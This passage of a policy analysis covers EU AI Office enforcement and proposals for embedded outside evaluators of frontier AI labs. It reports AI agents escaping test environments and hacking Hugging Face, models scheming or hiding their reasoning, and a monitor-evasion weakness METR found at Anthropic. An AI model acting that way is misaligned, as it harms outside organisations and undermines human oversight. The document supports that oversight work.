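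The later date probably comes from the public announcement. 29 August was a Saturday, and Virkkunen wrote about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*.

Many reports mention "more than 30 companies", which gives an inflated idea of how many had to answer questions about outside evaluators. The AI Office sent two sets of requests:

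- Safety and security: these went to some developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The Commission has not published the number or names of the recipients.
- Copyright and transparency: these went to more than 30 companies. They concerned compliance with copyright rules and the summaries of training data that the Act requires.

Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) links the figure of 30 to the safety questions. Euractiv and Mondaq link it to the copyright questions, and Euractiv's account is more reliable because it comes from Virkkunen herself. Mätzler's account is consistent with Euractiv's, since he says providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55.

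Virkkunen told Euractiv that the requests did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with some of them, so a company's absence from the safety set would not mean that the Office had no interest in it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether they had received a request.

The safety questions covered how companies protect models from theft (including theft by an AI system), how much access they give outside evaluators, how they take account of outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Much of this overlaps with what signatories must put in their Model Reports. By asking several companies at once, the Office can compare their answers, for example on how much time they give evaluators. It can also put the same questions to Meta, which does not have to submit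 a Model Report under the Code.

The Office sent its questions ten days before OpenAI began to release Astra, so replies describing a company's usual practice in August might not cover how that model was evaluated. To find out, the Office would have to look at Astra's Model Report or ask again.

Accounts also differ on the penalty for ignoring a request. Mondaq says that a provider of a general-purpose model risks a fine. According to Euractiv, the Commission would first send a second request and could fine the company if it ignored that too. Mätzler notes that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information", which may explain Euractiv's milder account. The question has had no practical effect so far. Virkkunen said in November that every company had replied, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

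### Replies and follow-up questions

The replies were under review by 11 October, and in early November Virkkunen said the Office was still analysing them. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that using external experts to test a very capable model is an obligation under the AI Act.

Her remarks to journalists go further than the text of Article 55 and the AI Office's description of outside evaluators as a "key element". They don't change the law, and she may have been summarising the Act and the Code together. But her remarks suggest that the Commission might challenge a provider that uses only its own staff to evaluate its models, even if the provider hasn't signed the Code.

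On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had broken out of test environments and entered other organisations' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved, whether any had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). If they are right, outside evaluators will have a harder job too, because they often rely on a model's written reasoning to judge why it failed a test.

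The AI Office probably did not send another round of requests between August and November, although some October coverage suggests it did. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacking incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes Virkkunen, who had just told a summit in Dublin that the Office had sent requests about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". The August requests covered the same subjects, so she was probably describing those. A separate October letter remains possible, because Bot Mutiny adds that, according to Euronews, the Office wrote to the two companies after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient.

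"Investigating" is also imprecise, because an information request comes before any formal proceedings and does not imply that the recipient broke the rules. Virkkunen told ECO that the Commission always starts by requesting information and could also open investigations. She did not announce an investigation, an evaluation under Article 92 or a fine.

The Commission's confidence in what companies told it seems to have fallen between July and November. On 31 July, officials said that both companies had informed them of the incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By November, Virkkunen was complaining that the Commission lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. A provider can't report an incident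 it hasn't noticed, which is a reason to have outsiders check its test records.

### Whether the Act covers a model under test

The follow-up questions have exposed a legal problem that could affect outside evaluation. Some legal experts say the Act covers only models already on the market, and the incidents happened during tests. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase. But the official said the Act would apply if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

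The official's answer makes practical sense, because a rogue model does the same damage to a company's systems whether or not it has been released, but it is harder to reconcile with the wording of the Act. A provider places a model on the market by supplying it for distribution or use, and an agent that breaks out of a test hasn't been supplied to anyone. The Commission would have a better case if the model were a new version of one already on the market, because the Commission treats both as a single model.

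This dispute need not weaken Appendix 3.5. Outside evaluation happens before release, but the Commission can ask whether anyone qualified tested the model after the provider places it on the market. If a provider tests a model but never releases it, the evaluation might cause an incident without the Act clearly applying to anyone. At the scientific panel's meeting on 9 October, Virkkunen mentioned incidents involving independent evaluation organisations as well as AI companies. The Act's duties on general-purpose models fall on providers, so the Office may have to learn about an evaluator's mistake from the provider of the model being tested.

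### Guidance on Appendix 3.5

Neither of the two bodies best placed to help interpret the requirement appears to have published guidance on it. The Signatory Taskforce brings together the AI Office and the companies that signed the Code. Its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered model safety, systemic-risk management and copyright, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

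The safety discussion concerned Measure 3.5, on monitoring after release, which readers could easily confuse with Appendix 3.5. The AI Office explained that a provider may analyse how people use a model and include the results in its risk assessment. This could help evaluators indirectly. For example, if usage records show that many customers connect a model to laboratory software, the next outside evaluation of biological risk should test the model with that software. But the explanation doesn't settle who qualifies as an evaluator or how long an evaluation should last.

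The scientific panel has been more involved in enforcement than in guidance. It contributed questions to the requests about the incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. On 23 November, its members discussed the scope of their first work on evaluations and on each of the four specified risks. The Commission's account mentions no advice on Appendix 3.5.

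Such advice may follow. Arab48 reports that Virkkunen referred to guiding companies on how to evaluate their models and how long this takes. Advice on time would be especially useful because the Code gives 20 business days only as an example. The Office could, for instance, say that it expects at least 20 days for any flagship model and a written reason for anything shorter. Providers would then know before signing a contract that they had to justify a shorter period.

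The closest thing to guidance so far is the AI Office's October report on scoring evaluators. Its criteria would not apply to everyone who evaluates a model under EU rules. The European Commission said in its call for workshop participants that the workshop did not cover requirements for scientific panel members or for experts the Commission appoints. An evaluator could therefore score well enough to work for a provider but still be ineligible to test the same model for the Commission.

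### Checking what providers say

The information requests, like Model Reports, depend mostly on providers' own accounts. In November, three AI policy groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) addressed this problem in an open letter to EU leaders. Uuk reports that they want the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, including their evaluation results.

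The AI Office can start without running a full evaluation of its own. It could choose one evaluation from each company's reply, ask the evaluator when it tested the model and what access it had, and compare the answers with the company's account. If a provider said that an evaluator had 20 days with a helpful-only version and the evaluator said 12, the Office would have a specific discrepancy to investigate. Since evaluators may be reluctant to contradict a client, the Office should ask for documents such as access logs as well as opinions.

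The AI Office already has some of the people it would need. Before enforcement began, Agence Europe reported that more than 40 of the Office's 140-plus staff worked in its AI safety unit. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser, Professor Abate, whose role, according to Mätzler, is to support model testing and evaluation. A team that size could easily compare records, but repeating an outside firm's tests on several flagship models would take many more specialists.

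## What would evaluators embedded inside the company add?

Most outside evaluators see a model but little of the company that uses it, so they can't tell the AI Office much about what happens inside the company. Embedded evaluators would see both. The European Commission defines embedded evaluation, which no EU rule requires, as giving qualified, independent evaluators "employee-like access" to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. This access would help most with evaluating loss of control, because that risk depends heavily on how a company uses and supervises its own models.

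### How it differs from testing a finished model

A typical outside evaluation lasts days or weeks and examines one version of a model shortly before release. By then the company's own staff may have used the model for months. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

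*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a white paper from the research organisation GovAI, recommends giving evaluators access to internal systems, staff and records. An embedded evaluator could run a test through the live monitoring system, ask an engineer why no alarm sounded, and compare the answer with the incident log. A remote evaluator would have to rely on the company to build a copy of the system and keep it up to date.

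Embedded evaluators can also widen their inquiry more easily. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating what the models had done. They stayed for six days and asked for more complete records when the first set was limited. But working on site did not give them full access. They still could not question the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly.

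GovAI's paper recommends keeping evaluators inside the company continuously, because companies change their internal models, tools and monitoring so often that findings quickly go out of date. It compares this with American nuclear power, where the regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant. The comparison is limited because those inspectors work for a public authority, while embedded AI evaluators are currently there at the company's invitation.

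### A danger visible only from inside

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer's internal systems in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors Anthropic's AI agents. The weaknesses METR found included a simple change that could make an agent's activity appear to come from a different source, so that the monitors ignored it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

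A remote evaluator might discover that a model sometimes tries to hide its actions, but could not discover that the company would fail to notice, because that flaw was in the company's systems.

A company's own statistics can also obscure such gaps. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1 per cent of internal traffic, but it did not monitor the models' written reasoning during the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. If a company's agents carried out 10 million tasks a day, missing 0.1 per cent would leave 10,000 unmonitored. An embedded evaluator could find out what the agents on those tasks could access.

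### Four proposals compared

Three of the main proposals date from September 2026: an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, GovAI's white paper and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Hungary followed in October with an informal discussion paper. It proposes a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts who could take part in developing and testing advanced models, according to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026).

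The Apollo Research column below also draws on its usual fee policy and its November agreement with OpenAI.

| Issue | AI Evaluator Forum | GovAI | Apollo Research | Hungary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The company, which should use several organisations | The company and evaluator agree terms in advance | OpenAI chose Apollo Research | A team of EU experts, with prior vetting and security clearance |
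| Who pays | No fixed payer, but funding must survive an unfavourable finding | Terms must protect independence | Generally the client, at a market rate | Not in press accounts |
| What they may see | Whatever senior risk assessors see, except customers' and other third parties' sensitive data | Whatever comparable internal staff see; a refusal needs a specific reason | Employee-equivalent access in principle; selected material at OpenAI | Work during development and testing |
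| What they may publish | Findings and evidence, after a time-limited redaction process | Detailed reports at least quarterly, with narrow redactions | Two reports, with redactions for confidentiality | Not in press accounts |
| How disputes end | Evaluators can go directly to the board | A senior employee, then the board and eventually a government body | Apollo Research can explain publicly how redactions limit its conclusions | The team could slow or stop development |

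The proposals differ most on what happens when a company rejects a serious finding. The AI Evaluator Forum and GovAI rely mainly on the board and on publicity, which may work if directors or customers care about the finding but don't let the evaluator stop anything. Hungary's team could intervene itself. Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* (2026) reports that the paper would require independent evaluators in advanced AI laboratories.

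Hungary's plan would almost certainly need new legislation, because the AI Act regulates general-purpose models mainly through their place on the EU market. The plan would also be hard to enforce in laboratories outside the EU, and hard to staff. Four experts at each of ten companies would require 40 people, while AP reported that the AI Office was adding 38 for all its monitoring of AI companies. Finland and Estonia also want more European expertise and have called for an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*.

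The rules on redaction matter almost as much as the right to publish. The AI Evaluator Forum would let companies redact material to protect "critical interests" in intellectual property, a phrase that a company could stretch to cover much of how it trains a model. GovAI's paper adds a useful check by asking evaluators to say whether a redaction affects their conclusions.

Apollo Research has the most specific plan for what to investigate. It focuses on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to support:

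- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
- The model never attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect reasoning about subversion.

Embedded access matters especially for the first claim. According to GovAI's paper, signs of scheming can appear during training and then disappear because the model learns to phrase its reasoning innocently or stops writing it down. Evaluators who see only the final version would miss these signs. With saved versions from earlier in training, they could look for when the signs appeared and examine the training tasks that came before.

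The third claim is much harder to prove. Suppose evaluators read 3,000 randomly chosen records of a model's work and find no attempt at subversion. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1 per cent, or 10,000 attempts in 10 million records. Some records may also be missing. In the Hugging Face case, METR and Redwood Research estimated that this was true for about 10 per cent of agent activity. Evaluators could reasonably conclude that attempts are rare, but they could hardly confirm that none happened.

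### What the companies promised and what followed

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an outside review team with "ongoing access". The team would have desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of internal risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Both were public promises rather than contracts, and neither created a duty under EU law.

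Anthropic's paid arrangement with Faculty does not seem to meet the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with their host, because Accenture does other work for Anthropic.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, according to the newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Organisation | Subject | Length or status |
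|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward) | A further study of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 |
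| Goodfire | Training problems visible in a model's internal workings | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These agreements give outsiders far more than an ordinary pre-release test does. Apollo Research will see unreleased models, versions saved during training, and behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is examining.

But the access falls short of Altman's promise. thezvi notes that the evaluators cannot use OpenAI's internal messaging system, that OpenAI limits which staff they may speak to, and that none of the four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI calls this a first phase and links it to the White House accord. According to NPR, the accord promises work with an outside "auditor or evaluator". Promising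 to work with an outside evaluator is a much weaker commitment than promising employee-like access.

Apollo Research's agreement also says it cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers if OpenAI refuses, which is a valuable safeguard, but an employee's account of a problem that left no written record could still stay private.

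Using four organisations should reduce dependence on any one evaluator's judgement. But their subjects overlap only partly, so OpenAI will get few of the direct comparisons between evaluators that the AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to encourage.

### The AI Office's January 2027 workshop

On 27 November 2026 the AI Office invited experts to propose ways to conduct embedded evaluations, ahead of an online workshop in January 2027. It will choose participants based on their proposals and circulate a combined document for comment. The consultation does not require providers to host evaluators.

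The European Commission's questions cover three main subjects:

- Qualifications: what embedded evaluators should show beyond the Office's baseline criteria, and who should grade them.
- Access: whether they should see internal-only models, training data, deployment logs, monitoring systems and incident records, and whether providers should warn them about new training methods. The Office also asks how long they should stay, and how to resolve disputes when they want to widen their inquiry.
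- Publication: what they may say about their methods, their findings and any access the provider refused, and when a provider may redact or delay a report.

The question about refused access is particularly useful because, if a report lists only the systems that evaluators examined, readers can't tell whether the evaluators ignored the others or were refused access to them.

The Office also asks which systemic risks embedded evaluation suits best. A good answer would separate risks that depend on a company's internal practices from those that depend mostly on what users can get a model to do. For example, embedded evaluators would add little to a study of whether a chatbot can change volunteers' opinions.

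### Capture, secrecy and cost

The strongest objection is that evaluators who spend months beside a company's staff may start to think like them or want to join them. Bak-Coleman criticises AEF-1 because its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. In his invented example, an evaluator receives a job offer at four times their current salary midway through an assessment. Embedded work makes such offers more likely because managers can watch the evaluator work every day.

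As a partial remedy, American banking law bars some senior examiners from taking paid work from a bank for one year after supervising it. GovAI's paper also suggests that colleagues outside the company periodically review the embedded team's findings. That would help with gradual loss of perspective, though a reviewer who depends on the same contract has some of the same incentives.

Embedded evaluators may overhear plans that have nothing to do with safety, and employees may censor themselves when outsiders are present. A company may also fear that a court will demand the evaluators' records, as when a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. While embedding remains voluntary, only companies that accept it take on these risks, which is a good reason to apply any future requirement to all leading providers.

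The security objection is weaker. Remote access to sensitive systems sends login details over the internet, where an attacker might steal them. On site, the company can provide the laptops, lock the room and check what leaves the building. But these precautions could conflict with the Code's protection of test data, because a company that logs everything on an evaluator's laptop may record the test questions and results. The contract should therefore separate security logs from test data.

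Embedding also uses a lot of scarce labour. Six people working full time for four months work about 500 person-days, as much as four outside evaluations in the middle supply estimate above. Two resident evaluators at each of ten providers would work about 4,400 person-days a year, compared with 7,200 for all the pre-release evaluations in that estimate. Computing adds to the cost. METR and Redwood Research's analysis of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 in AI model credits.

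Better access would not settle every disagreement either. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, points out that providers make value judgements that look technical. For instance, when OpenAI measured Astra's dangerous capabilities, it counted refusals as successes because it preferred to overstate the model's abilities rather than miss them. An embedded evaluator could expose such a choice, but would still need an outside standard to judge it. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the points at which providers must explain these choices.

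The companies also keep control over whom they admit. Martino Lena notes that a few days before Amodei's promise, Anthropic withheld pre-release access to its Mythos 5.1 model from the UK's AI Security Institute.

### Would embedded work count under the Code?

Embedded evaluators could satisfy Appendix 3.5 for a given risk, because the appendix does not specify where evaluators must work. They would still have to meet the same conditions as other outside evaluators, including finishing their tests before the model reaches the market.

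However, much of what embedded evaluators do would not count towards Appendix 3.5, which requires outsiders to conduct model evaluations. Checking whether a company's monitors cover all its agents, for example, evaluates the company's safeguards rather than a model. That check could still strengthen the provider's wider risk assessment. Of OpenAI's four projects, those of Apollo Research and METR look most likely to count, and only for loss of control. For the risks of biological weapons, cyber offence and manipulation, OpenAI would need other evaluators or an exemption.

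Embedding could matter more in future because the Code requires the state of the art. *Frontier AI Auditing* sets out levels of assurance that range from time-limited audits to continuous verification. Charnock and colleagues place even remote access to a model's activations and gradients at the most innovative level of their scheme, and embedded access goes further. A handful of short pilots is not enough to make embedding the accepted standard at the end of 2026.

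That could change quickly if most leading companies host evaluators and publish the results. Laws outside the EU may speed this up. California's governor asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether to require embedded evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The AI Office would have a stronger case for expecting companies to host evaluators if an experiment showed that embedded teams find more problems than remote ones. For example, a provider could plant several faults in a copy of its monitoring system and compare how many each team finds.

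Even then, the standard should depend on the risk. A provider that relies on internal monitoring to control its agents would struggle to defend an assessment that no outsider could check from inside the company. But a remote team could still meet the state of the art when testing whether a model can guide a novice through growing a pathogen, if it had a helpful-only version of the model, good biologists and enough time.
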